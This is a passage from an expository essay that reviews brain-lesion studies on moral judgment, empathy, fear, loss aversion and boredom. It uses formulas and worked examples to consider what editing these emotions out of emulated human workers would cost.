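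Their remedy, the CNI model, uses four versions of each dilemma. In one example, a hospital director must decide what to do about a student volunteer who has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the choice is whether to give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one of these, and only causes stomach cramps in the other. In the other two versions, the choice is whether to take her out of quarantine for treatment that would save her life but risk spreading the virus. Here the duty of care favours acting, and the virus again either is deadly or only causes cramps.

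From the pattern of answers, the model estimates three probabilities. C is the probability that a person goes by the consequences. If not, N is the probability that the person goes by the moral norm. If neither decides the matter, I is the probability of preferring to do nothing. When the drug would kill the student but save many others, the chance of a yes is:

C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose Anna has C = 0.6, N = 0.75 and I = 0.5. Her chance of giving the drug is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 65%. Ben has C = 0.3, N = 0 and I = 0.5, so his chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.5, also 65%. An ordinary dilemma study would score them as equally utilitarian. In the version with stomach cramps, the first term, C, drops out because the consequences now favour leaving the student alone. Anna would then have a 5% chance of killing the student, and Ben a 35% chance.

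The estimates for C and N are fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between tests a month apart. The estimate for I is much less stable, with a correlation of 0.41.

Koenigs and colleagues did not vary the stakes in this way, so their data cannot show whether the patients resemble Anna or Ben. The patients' refusal to abandon the man at the roadside counts against complete indifference to norms. However, *Cold or calculating?* links certain utilitarian judgments in healthy people to reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a small area within or bordering the vmPFC, and interprets this as a weaker aversion to harming. That would make the patients' approval of sacrifices look more like Ben's than Anna's.

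Damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobes that supports memory and the ability to picture scenes, shifts answers in the opposite direction from ventromedial prefrontal damage. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage on both sides. The patients approved 34% of the high-conflict sacrifices, compared with 65% for eleven healthy men. The patients described following a gut feeling that harming anyone was wrong, and most did not picture the scene. The healthy men imagined it vividly and thought ahead to the lives saved.

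McCormick and colleagues conclude that people normally make moral judgments by combining revulsion with an imagined future, and that revulsion dominates when they cannot imagine the future. Their patients had stronger skin conductance responses than the healthy men, as this account predicts, but this was true for every type of scenario, including those without moral content. The healthy men also developed rules as they went along, such as allowing the sacrifice of someone already dying, which may be hard for people with severe memory problems.

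The same experiment weakens Koenigs's famous result a little. Koenigs's patients approved 70.5% of the high-conflict sacrifices, barely more than McCormick's healthy men did, so how abnormal the patients look depends heavily on who is in the small comparison group.

### The poison that was only sugar

Moral judgments are more often about other people's conduct than about one's own choices in a disaster. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, asked nine patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people to rate actions in everyday stories from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). For example, someone might put sugar in a friend's coffee believing it to be poison, or poison believing it to be sugar.

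The patients judged successful harms, accidents and harmless acts much as the comparison groups did, but they were far more lenient towards failed attempts to harm. All nine rated the failed attempts as more permissible than the accidents, while the comparison groups tended to do the opposite. The patients still took some account of intention, since they rated a failed poisoning as worse than innocently sweetening the coffee.

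Young and colleagues suggest that the patients react emotionally to what actually happens but much less to what they have to infer, such as someone's intent to kill. They did not measure emotion during the task, so this remains a reasonable guess. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* connects this idea to the patients' other difficulties, because future losses are also absent from the immediate situation.

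This is hard to describe as utilitarian, because anyone who wanted to prevent deaths would have good reason to worry that a poisoner who picked up the wrong jar might pick up the right one next time. An emulated safety inspector with this deficit could score well on a test about accidents and then treat an act of sabotage as acceptable because the device had failed to go off.

### Injury before adulthood

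All of these patients had grown up with an intact vmPFC. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also studied people injured during development, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. The early-injury group was more likely than any other to approve self-serving harms, such as harming an annoying boss. People injured as adults rejected such harms, as people normally do. The early-injury group still gave ordinary answers to questions without moral content and to questions about minor wrongs that protect others, such as lying to save people from physical harm.

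Antonio Damasio's group had earlier described two patients with early prefrontal damage whose social and moral reasoning was defective, and whose behaviour did not improve when others tried to correct it. People who suffer similar injuries as adults also behave badly, but their social and moral reasoning stays intact. Together, the cases suggest that people need this region, and perhaps the emotions it supports, to learn to give weight to others' interests. The conclusion is tentative, because there are very few cases and a childhood brain injury also affects development in many other ways.

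If this is right, an edited worker might seem to have a sound conscience until it entered a new profession, or its society changed, and it had to learn why it should care about an unfamiliar kind of harm.

### Working for a stranger

People can know a rule without putting any effort into following it. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) measured effort with a handle that records how hard someone squeezes. The study tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people.

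Each participant first squeezed as hard as possible to set a personal maximum. On every trial they could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze at 30% to 70% of that maximum and earn between two and ten credits, which were converted into money. On half of the 150 trials the money went to the participant, and on the other half it went to a stranger. The participant had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving round a door. The stranger was working for the researchers, but no participant reported doubting that the choices affected a real person.

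The patients earned about as much as everyone else when they worked for themselves, but about a quarter less than either comparison group when they worked for the stranger. The three groups had similar levels of apathy, and the patients were no more depressed than the others, so the injury had not simply made them listless. However, they accepted fewer of the easiest offers than healthy people did.

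Lockwood and colleagues described the choices with a formula in which effort eats into reward:

value of working = reward − K × effort²

Reward is the number of credits, and effort runs from level 2 (a 30% squeeze) to level 6 (70%). Because effort is squared, each extra level reduces the reward's value more than the one before. K is estimated separately for each person, once for working for themselves and once for working for the stranger. A high K means that the reward quickly stops seeming worthwhile as effort increases.

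Suppose the offer is six credits for the stranger at effort level 4. Someone with damage outside the vmPFC might have a K of 0.2 (an invented but plausible figure). The offer is then worth 6 − 0.2 × 4² = 2.8 credits, more than the one credit for resting, so this person squeezes. The vmPFC patients' K for the stranger was about 2.2 times as high, or 0.44 in this example. For them the offer is worth 6 − 0.44 × 4², or about −1 credit, so they rest. When the credits were for themselves, the two groups had almost the same K.

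People do not always take the better option, so the model has another number, β, for how consistently they choose it. The usual formula for the probability of working is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)), where d is the value of working minus the value of resting. With β at 1, the person with other brain damage would squeeze about 86% of the time and the vmPFC patient about 12%. Lockwood and colleagues found no sign that the groups differed in β. The vmPFC patients seem to have valued the stranger's gain less, rather than choosing at random.

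Even after choosing to work, the patients reached the required force 95% of the time for themselves but only 87% of the time for the stranger. Healthy people reached it about 97% of the time for both. Since the patients clearly could squeeze hard enough, Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality". It would be hard to detect in a worker who agreed to help a colleague and then did it slightly badly.

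The location of the damage mattered too. Patients with damage on the inner (medial) surface of the vmPFC, including the subgenual cingulate, were less willing to help and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage further to the side (lateral) helped the stranger relatively more than other vmPFC patients did, and put in less effort for themselves. The peaks of these opposite effects were only about 1.5 centimetres apart. The boundaries of these areas vary between people, and even 25 patients are few for such a map, so I don't expect the exact locations to hold up. But if the effects are real, edits to nearly the same spot in an emulated brain could make one worker more selfish and another less so.

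### Trusting, and paying back

Helping a stranger in Lockwood's task took only effort, while the trust game required patients to rely on another person and then be reliable themselves. In this game, an investor chooses how much of a sum to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. Moretto and colleagues had ten patients with vmPFC damage play both roles, along with ten people with damage outside the frontal lobes and ten healthy people.

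The patients sent other people €5.80 from an average stake of €9, while both comparison groups sent less than €4. When a computer chose the repayment at random, the groups no longer differed reliably. The healthy players were warier of a person than of a computer, presumably because they dislike being cheated more than being unlucky. The patients treated the two alike, though they expected about the same repayment from people as everyone else did. An earlier study found no such difference in trust, possibly because it offered players only a yes-or-no choice.

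As trustees, the patients returned €4.10 on average, against €5.72 for healthy players, so greater generosity can't explain the large investments. People with other brain damage returned an amount in between, so some of the shortfall may come from brain injury in general. Earlier researchers also found reduced repayment and linked it to a weaker sense of guilt.

### Willing to empathise

The evidence so far suggests that the patients care less about other people, but a recent experiment complicates this. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, expected 13 patients to avoid empathy when they had the choice. On each of 40 trials, participants picked one of two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. Depending on the deck, they had to write about what the child was feeling or describe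 how the child looked.

The patients picked the feeling deck 47% of the time, people with other brain damage 44% and healthy people 37%. In another version, participants could judge either their own reaction to a picture or someone else's, and all three groups chose someone else's about a third of the time. Healthy people found it harder to write about the children's feelings than about their appearance, but the patients reported no clear difference.

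With 13 patients, the experiment could detect only a large difference between groups, and seven of the patients had damage on only one side. But the patients' averages were no lower than the other groups', so the small sample does little to explain the lack of a difference. The effects of medial and lateral damage may also have cancelled out, but Lockwood's patients had the same mix of damage and still helped less.

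Scheffer and colleagues think the patients may be willing to empathise but bad at it. People with vmPFC damage often misread faces and voices, and may find the task easy because they do less of what it requires. Scheffer and colleagues did not test how accurately these patients could read emotions. They also suggest that the patients may lack the bodily reaction that normally turns attention to someone's suffering into concern and help. This suggestion needs more evidence, because bodily feedback seems to matter little for the gambling task.

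I think the different demands of the two tasks explain more. Choosing a deck commits a person only to writing a few lines, and the deck itself is a reminder that there are feelings to consider. Lockwood's participants had to squeeze a handle repeatedly to earn money for someone else. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment without such a reminder, in which participants overheard a stranger talking about a personal tragedy before a round of the Ultimatum Game. Healthy people then gave more money to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

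On this reading, the patients will consider another person's feelings when someone asks them to, but those feelings have less influence on what they do afterwards. But Scheffer's patients came from Iowa and Lockwood's from Oxford, and neither group did the other's task, so we don't know whether someone who chose to write about the refugee child would also have let go of the handle too soon.

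## Fear, risk and generosity after amygdala damage

The best evidence on what else people lose when they lose one emotion concerns fear. Damage to the vmPFC disturbs several emotions at once, so it can't isolate the effects of losing one. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain and leave most of the rest intact.

People develop the disease if they inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. It makes the skin papery and scars the vocal cords, so many patients have a hoarse voice. In most patients, calcium also builds up in and around the amygdala over the years, but some don't have this buildup, at least while they are young. *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease* (Staniloiu and Markowitsch, 2023) describes a 19-year-old man who had the mutation but no significant calcium in his brain. Only about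 a hundred cases are known worldwide, according to Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026), and researchers have studied only a handful of patients closely.

### S.M.

The most famous patient with amygdala damage is a woman known as S.M., whom researchers in Iowa have followed for decades. She scores in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory and language. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44 and reported the results in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

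S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but when they took her to an exotic pet shop, she went straight to the snakes. She held one for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and saying "This is so cool!" She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they could bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch an animal she knew was dangerous, she said she was overcome with curiosity.

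At Halloween the researchers took her through a haunted house in an old sanatorium. She led the way down the dark passages while five women she had never met lagged behind and screamed. She laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and frightened one with a poke in the head. She reported no fear but a lot of excitement, which she compared to riding a rollercoaster.

S.M. also watched ten clips from frightening films, mixed with clips meant to cause other emotions. She laughed at the happy ones and shouted in revulsion at the disgusting ones. The frightening clips entertained her, although she remarked that most people would probably find them scary. So she understands what fear is and what causes it in other people, but this knowledge does almost nothing to restrain her. Losing fear did not make her placid, and removing it from someone else might make them more likely to meddle with things.

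Three times a day for three months, a handheld computer prompted S.M. to rate her feelings against a list of 50 emotion words. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six words: "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful", as expected, but also "guilty" and "ashamed". Feinstein and colleagues conclude that her deficit is largely confined to fear. The diary leaves some doubt about that, since no healthy people kept one for comparison, and many people might report no guilt at a random moment.

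She has been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, nearly killed in an act of domestic violence, and explicitly threatened with death. She remembers being upset and angry but not afraid. Feinstein and colleagues think she has great trouble noticing looming threats and learning to avoid them. Some of the danger must come from her surroundings, since she lives in a poor, high-crime area, and nobody has compared her history with her neighbours'. But her behaviour in the pet shop makes it plausible that she also gets into dangerous situations that other people would avoid.

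Amygdala damage can also have a benefit. Two clinical psychologists who interviewed S.M. without knowing her condition found her resilient, even "heroic". Feinstein and colleagues suggest that people like her may be immune to post-traumatic stress disorder, and mention supporting evidence from war veterans with amygdala damage. These findings could support editing emulated workers for their own good.

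### Panic without an amygdala

Two years later, the same researchers found something that did frighten S.M. They asked her and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. They expected the women to stay calm because, in mice, the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and triggers fear.

All three patients panicked, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M. cried for help. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports that it was the first fear she had felt since childhood. Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would be only about a 4% chance that all three patients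 were among the six people who panicked, so the damage may have made panic more likely. The Iowa researchers suggest that a working amygdala normally restrains panic.

Before the test, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their heart rates rose, while the patients showed no fear. The patients therefore lacked the early fear that can prevent harm, but still felt fear's unpleasantness in full.

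Carbon dioxide acts on the brain as well as the body, so Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, tested a drug that acts mainly outside the brain. They injected isoproterenol, which resembles adrenaline, into two of these patients, identical twins known as B.G. and A.M. Both became anxious, and B.G. had a full panic attack with severe breathlessness. A.M. felt her heart pounding but was not breathless. At lower doses neither twin noticed any change in heartbeat or breathing, though most healthy people did. The amygdala may therefore help people notice what their bodies are doing, but a strong enough signal from the body can cause fear without it.

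The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux said in Nature that there was plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to people's responses to threats, but very little that it generates the conscious feeling of fear. Deleting the amygdala from an emulated diver might remove the dread of a risky dive but leave the terror of running out of air.

### Gambling without caution

Most people turn down a coin toss that would win them $20 or lose them $15, even though it pays $2.50 on average. Economists call this loss aversion. They often describe it with a number, λ, for how much more a loss matters than a gain of the same size:

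value of the coin toss = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

A person accepts a gamble if its value is above zero. Someone with a λ of 1 weighs losses and gains equally, so they decide by the average result. A λ of 2 is a common rough figure for healthy people.

| Coin toss | Value with λ = 2 | Value with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Win $20 or lose $5 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Win $20 or lose $15 | −$5.00 | $2.50 |
| Win $20 or lose $20 | −$10.00 | $0 |

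Benedetto De Martino and colleagues at Caltech offered gambles like these to two people whose amygdalae had been destroyed by Urbach-Wiethe disease. Healthy people of the same age and education were strongly loss-averse. The patients took risky gambles much more often and showed no loss aversion (a λ of about 1).

Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, takes this to mean that the amygdala triggers a sense of caution when people might lose money. But in these gambles, caution lowers average winnings. A hundred coin tosses that each win $20 or lose $15 would earn $250 on average, and an emulated trader who placed thousands of small bets might well do better without loss aversion. The danger would be a bet large enough to ruin the firm, because a trader who considered only the average payoff would give no extra weight to a loss that ended all further trading.

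Amygdala damage doesn't remove every emotional bias about money. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested the twins B.G. and A.M. on the framing effect, the tendency to gamble more when the same choice is described as a loss. A player might start with €50 and choose between a 20% chance of keeping everything and a sure option, described either as keeping €10 or as losing €40.

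Brain scans had linked the amygdala to this effect, so Talmi and colleagues expected the twins not to show it, but they did. Healthy women gambled about 23% more often when the sure option sounded like a loss, and the twins gambled 15% and 18% more often, well within the normal range. On the usual economic account, this is compatible with De Martino's result, because loss aversion concerns how people weigh losses against gains, whereas the framing effect depends on whether a choice seems to be between gains or between losses.

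Talmi and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of healthy people would gamble less overall than the twins did, but with only two patients the difference was not statistically significant. They think a lifelong difficulty in learning from wins and losses could explain the twins' extra gambling. They also warn that the disease may have affected the twins since early childhood, which would have given other parts of the brain time to take over some of the amygdala's functions. Monkeys that lose the amygdala in infancy become more fearful around other monkeys, while those that lose it as adults do not.

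Other tests of caution also conflict. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease behaved less anxiously than 17 healthy women when weighing a reward against a threat. In *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, damage to the hippocampus changed people's decisions to approach a reward under threat, but damage to the amygdala did not. Fear probably depends on more of the brain than the amygdala, so altering the amygdala may leave some caution in place.

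### Damage to one part of the amygdala

The largest known group of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease lives in and around Namaqualand, a dry region of South Africa. Nautilus traces the local mutation to a brother and sister who emigrated from Cologne in the 1600s. The psychologist Helena Thornton and her colleagues found 34 people with the disease. The neuroscientist Jack van Honk then excluded those with conditions that could confuse the results, such as alcoholism, which left a handful of women.

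Van Honk and a student, David Terburg, expected the women to be as fearless as S.M. They seemed calm and good-natured, but tests showed stronger fear responses than normal and high rates of anxiety. Three of them had much more trouble than healthy women ignoring signs of bodily threat that were irrelevant to their task, according to *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception*. The researchers needed five years to get their first findings published.

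One explanation comes from brain scans, which showed that the calcium in these women was concentrated in the basolateral amygdala, which links cues and actions to their outcomes, and had spared the central-medial amygdala. In rats, the central-medial part drives fast defensive reactions such as freezing, and the basolateral part helps control them. On this account, S.M. lost both the defensive reactions and the control over them, while the South African women lost only the control.

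In other respects the women live ordinary lives. Nautilus describes one of them, Maria, who at 47 has a job, runs a household and is raising two teenage sons. She could hardly recall being unhappy, though she mentioned throwing out her partner over his drinking. Van Honk says that people who talk to her notice nothing wrong, and he describes the women as kind by nature. Researchers needed specially designed experiments to find out what the women had lost.

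### Trusting the wrong person

In some of those experiments, the women were investors in the trust game, which vmPFC patients had also played. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues had three of the women play a single round. They invested twice as much as healthy women, though both groups expected equally little in return. This looks more like generosity than misplaced trust.

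A later version of the game gave players time to learn. In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* (2019), Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues had five women with damage to the basolateral amygdala and 17 healthy people play 52 rounds. Players began each round with ten units of money and played with one of two trustees, in random order. The generous trustee always returned at least as much as the player had invested, and the selfish one never returned more than that.

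The healthy players learned the difference between the trustees, sending the generous one 7.5 units on average and the selfish one 4.1. The patients sent 5.3 and 5.2, and their investments in the two hardly changed from beginning to end. The patients were not especially generous this time, and they earned less money than the healthy players.

Near the end, the players also rated their trust in each partner from 0 to 100. The patients gave the generous trustee 63 and the selfish one 35. The healthy players' ratings were further apart, at 77 and 24, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Healthy players who gave a higher rating also invested more in that round, but the patients' ratings had no detectable influence on what they invested. The patients may well have known who was cheating them and kept investing anyway, much like the vmPFC patients who could say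 which decks were bad and still chose them. Rosenberger and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because the five patients' ratings varied a lot.

A further game replaced the trustees with two raffle boxes that paid out at the same odds as the trustees had. The patients learned to buy more tickets for the winning box but not fewer for the losing one. Their purchases from the losing box rose from 4.6 to 7.6 tickets a round, while healthy players cut theirs from 7.7 to 2.2. Afterwards, the patients could identify the more profitable box about as well as healthy players could. So they could learn from a machine's rewards, but they learned little from losses, and even reliable generosity from human partners did not change their behavior.

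### Refusing every sacrifice

The same group of women is unusually reluctant to approve sacrificing a life in moral dilemmas. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) gave five of them and 11 healthy people with similar backgrounds the 50 scenarios that Koenigs had used with vmPFC patients. In the dilemmas about sacrificing a life, the patients said yes 61 percentage points less often than the healthy participants. The study was small, but every patient approved fewer sacrifices than every healthy participant.

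In the standard trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. All the healthy participants would divert it, and none of the patients would. In another scenario, testing a vaccine would kill one person and save millions. All but one of the healthy participants agreed to the test, and none of the patients did. Some of the patients said that causing harm, even for a greater good, "hurts too much", according to Nautilus.

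Van Honk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from research on learning. A model-free system gives each type of action a stored value based on how such actions have turned out before, so pushing someone under a trolley feels terrible whatever the reason. A model-based system predicts what an action will lead to in the present situation and values that result. In rats, the model-based system depends on the basolateral amygdala. Without it, the researchers propose, the women have only the stored value of harming, which is always very bad.

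In one scenario, however, more than half of the patients, like the healthy participants, chose to encourage people to take a vaccine that would protect many and make a few ill. No identifiable person suffers here, and everyone is free to refuse the vaccine. The patients could evidently take benefits into account when they didn't have to harm somebody to get them. Their refusals in the other scenarios may therefore come from an unusually strong aversion to harming rather than an inability to weigh outcomes. These explanations can't be distinguished from this study, because it had no matching dilemmas in which the same sacrifice brought only trivial benefits. It's also unclear how specific the result is to the amygdala, since McCormick and colleagues found that people with damage to the hippocampus, which works closely with the basolateral amygdala, also approved of sacrifice less often.

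Whichever explanation is right, greater indifference to people is not part of it. The women refuse because the victim matters to them.

### Friends and strangers

When generosity costs them real money, the women can look selfish. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025), five women with the disease and 16 without it each named eight people they knew or could imagine meeting, from the person they felt closest to (social distance 1) through a bare acquaintance (50) to a complete stranger (100). The women then decided how much of a sum to share with each person.

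Nearly everyone gives less to people who are further away. Psychologists usually describe the decline with a simple formula, in which V is the amount a person would give up for someone at no distance at all:

amount given up = V ÷ (1 + k × distance)

The number k measures how steeply generosity falls. In an invented example, a woman with a k of 0.02 would give her closest friend 98% of V, an acquaintance at distance 50 half of it, and a stranger a third. With a k of 0.1, she would give them 91%, 17% and 9% respectively. This is roughly how the patients differed from the healthy women. They were almost normal with their closest friends and much less generous to everyone else, except for one patient who gave little even to her best friend. Differences in empathy, personality and the number of people they knew did not explain the result.

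This is hard to reconcile with the generous investments and the refusals to sacrifice anyone. In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, the psychologist Tobias Kalenscher, who led the study, argues that the patients fall back on simple habits when they have to balance their own interests against someone else's. These habits are to assume that people are honest in the trust game, never to harm anyone in the dilemmas, and to keep the money in the sharing task unless the other person is very close to them. They may have formed these habits in childhood and never revised them.

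In November 2025, Kalenscher and van Honk began to test this with a task in which the women earned money for other people instead of dividing it. The harder they squeezed a grip-force meter, the more they earned for people at various social distances. Healthy people squeeze much harder for those they love than for strangers. The patients squeezed just as hard for strangers as for loved ones, Kalenscher told Nautilus in its May 2026 report. In Lockwood's similar task, vmPFC patients let go too soon when the money was for a stranger, so the two kinds of damage seem to have opposite effects on effort for other people. The grip results are preliminary, and Nautilus gives no figures.

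Van Honk and Kalenscher propose that the basolateral amygdala combines the emotional pull of each consideration with the likely consequences, so that people can trade their own gain against someone else's and adjust as circumstances change. Kalenscher suspects that it does so together with the vmPFC, though he calls this speculative. Research on rats gives the proposal some support. Rats often choose a treat for themselves and another rat over a treat for themselves alone, but rats with basolateral damage show no preference.

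Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist who studies emotion and was not involved in the research, admires how van Honk links it to work on animals. She finds the emerging picture intriguing but is not yet entirely convinced. Her hesitation is reasonable, because the theory explains the women's generosity, selfishness and rigid refusal by assigning a different habit to each task, and it gives no rule for predicting which habit a new task will bring out. Before the grip-force test, a sceptic might have predicted that patients who gave strangers little money would also make little effort for them. The studies also draw on the same small pool of women from one region, so an oddity in one or two of them could affect all the results. The women's failure to adjust to what their partners do is the finding least open to these doubts, because Rosenberger measured it round by round.

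### Whether fearless people still care

S.M. doesn't fit the idea, proposed by some psychologists, that a faulty amygdala causes the callousness of psychopaths, who also tend to be fearless. She has never been convicted of a crime, and she once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) recount in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* that she also walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend.

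Researchers gave 21 people with amygdala damage the same card task they had used with vmPFC patients. The people with amygdala damage chose to write about the feelings of a child in a photograph, and not just the child's appearance, 43% of the time, compared with 39% for people with other brain damage and 52% for healthy people. These differences were not statistically significant. The other two groups found writing about the children's feelings more unpleasant than describing their appearance, while the people with amygdala damage found the two equally tolerable.

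Scheffer and colleagues suggest two reasons. The patients may be less inclined to shy away from other people's distress, or they may feel less in general, so that a child's misery affects them about as much as a neutral detail would. The patients' friends and relatives did not describe them as callous, which slightly favours the first. The study's main weakness is that all 21 patients had damage on only one side, and people with one-sided damage are often close to normal on tests of social emotion. The study supports the claim that amygdala damage needn't make people cold, but it can't show what happens when both sides are destroyed. The evidence on that comes only from S.M., Maria and a few others.

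Those few patients are still kind, perhaps excessively so. In January 2026 Maria was looking after two orphaned children who did not seem to be related to her. Kalenscher thinks her difficulty in weighing her own interests may make her unusually willing to help, and also easy to exploit. S.M. was living in poverty when she gave away her coat.

### Removing fear from a worker

The accountant who discovers that the firm is cheating its pensioners would probably still care about them after an edit that removed fear. Without fear of deletion, the accountant might even be more willing to report the fraud, although nobody has tested whether people with amygdala damage are braver on other people's behalf. The accountant would be more likely to go wrong in deciding whom to tell. Someone like the South African women might keep going back to a manager who had already betrayed their trust.

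How much a job requires fear seems to depend on where its dangers come from. An emulated translator or proofreader meets few threats, and its employer can restore it from a backup. But a buyer who negotiates with suppliers, a security officer or a crane operator has to notice a danger before it does any harm, sometimes after a single warning, and the people who get hurt may have no backup. The thought of S.M. operating a crane is alarming, partly because she lacks fear but more because of her curiosity.

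The patients' results suggest that explicit estimates of risk can replace fear only under certain conditions. S.M. knew that the snakes were dangerous, and the women in the trust game could apparently tell the cheat from the honest partner, but this knowledge did not guide their behavior. The twins in the framing experiment chose as sensibly as healthy people on trials where the display showed that the gamble had a 95% or only a 5% chance of paying off. The twins could see the odds as they chose, whereas the women in the trust game had to rely on their memory of how a person had treated them.

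A fearless worker could therefore probably handle risks that others had measured and shown to it. An employer could also have separate software block any action above a set level of risk, so that the worker's motivation mattered less. The software would cover known hazards but not a charming new supplier nobody had flagged, and the worker could not be relied on to report the gap. In unpublished tests that van Honk showed Nautilus, the South African women had trouble identifying smells and did not know it. Maria had said that her sense of smell was very good.

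If an editor weakened fear by turning down the amygdala, a partial edit could be worse than a complete one. The South African women show that turning down the wrong part can leave a person more anxious than before. The carbon dioxide experiment also suggests that weakening fear can backfire, since the women who were calmest beforehand panicked most. An editor who tested the result with pictures of snakes might never discover the problem. These women have also lived with the damage for many years, while an emulated worker would wake up with it.

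The evidence is therefore against removing fear from any worker who has to deal with strangers, physical danger or irreversible losses. Weakening fear might be defensible in narrow jobs with measured risks, or to relieve a worker whom terror is making miserable. Even then, the employer should check whether the edited copy stops trusting someone who has cheated it several times, and how it reacts when something goes badly wrong inside its simulated body.

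## What boredom does and what its removal would cost

Removing boredom looks much safer than removing fear. It is hard to picture anyone getting hurt because a colleague never gets bored, and an employer with years of dull work would have an obvious use for such a person. The edit might also be kind to an emulated worker, who could face more monotony than fits in a human lifetime.

*Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) defines boredom as the feeling of wanting to engage the mind but failing to. The wanting separates it from apathy. According to *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus* (2026), the psychologist William James hardly counted boredom as an emotion, because it lacks the marked bodily changes of fear or anger. Most theorists now count it as one, and think it gets people to leave unsatisfying situations. James's observation still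 matters for emulations, because a feeling that barely involves the body would probably survive the move to a crude virtual body.

### Knowing when to leave

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that boredom reflects an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could be doing. *Inattention over time-on-task* explains their argument that people can do only a few things at once, and that the longer they persist with one task, the less they usually gain from it compared with the alternatives. As the difference grows, they become more bored and their attention moves elsewhere.

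Suppose a task gives 10 points in the first round and 80% of the previous round's points in each later round, so the first five rounds give 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and 4.10. Other tasks give 5 points every round, and there are 20 rounds in total. The task first gives less than 5 in the fifth round, so the best time to switch is after the fourth.

| Rounds on the fading task | Points from it | Points from other tasks | Total |
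|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 80 | 109.5 |
| 8 | 41.6 | 60 | 101.6 |
| 12 | 46.6 | 40 | 86.6 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 0 | 49.4 |

Leaving a few rounds late loses little, but never leaving forfeits more than half of the possible total, so boredom can be useful without being precise. Ecologists apply the same rule to foraging animals, which do best if they abandon a patch of food once it yields less than the average for their surroundings. Other animals may also feel something similar to boredom. Burn, Ng and Parker (2025), in *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task*, note that animals become averse to continuous, repetitive tasks.

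### Learning something new

In ordinary life, people can find out how rewarding other tasks are only by trying them, which means giving up some of the reward they could get from continuing their current one. Psychologists call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A diner faces it when choosing between a restaurant that is reliably good and a new one that might be better.

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom tracks the value of exploring. They add a second term to the value of an action:

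total value = expected reward + value of information

Suppose the current task gives a steady 5.5 points a round, and a new one gives either 2 or 8 points every round, with equal odds. Trying the new task once reveals which. It averages 5 points, so trying it is a bad choice with one round left. With 20 rounds left, a worker who tries it earns 133.25 points on average, against 110 for staying with the current task. A worker who finds an 8 can keep it for all 20 rounds, and one who finds a 2 loses only 3.5 points before switching back.

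Agrawal and colleagues simulated a similar choice, in which one option always gave a reward of 1 and the other's reward started at 0 and drifted up or down at random. The longer the simulated agent stuck with the steady option, the more uncertain the drifting option's reward became. Eventually the drifting option was worth checking, although its expected reward was still 0. This could explain why people get more bored over time even if the task doesn't change. Agrawal and colleagues explain mental fatigue differently, as a sign that it would be useful to stop and mentally replay past experience. If they are right, a worker who could not be bored would still get tired.

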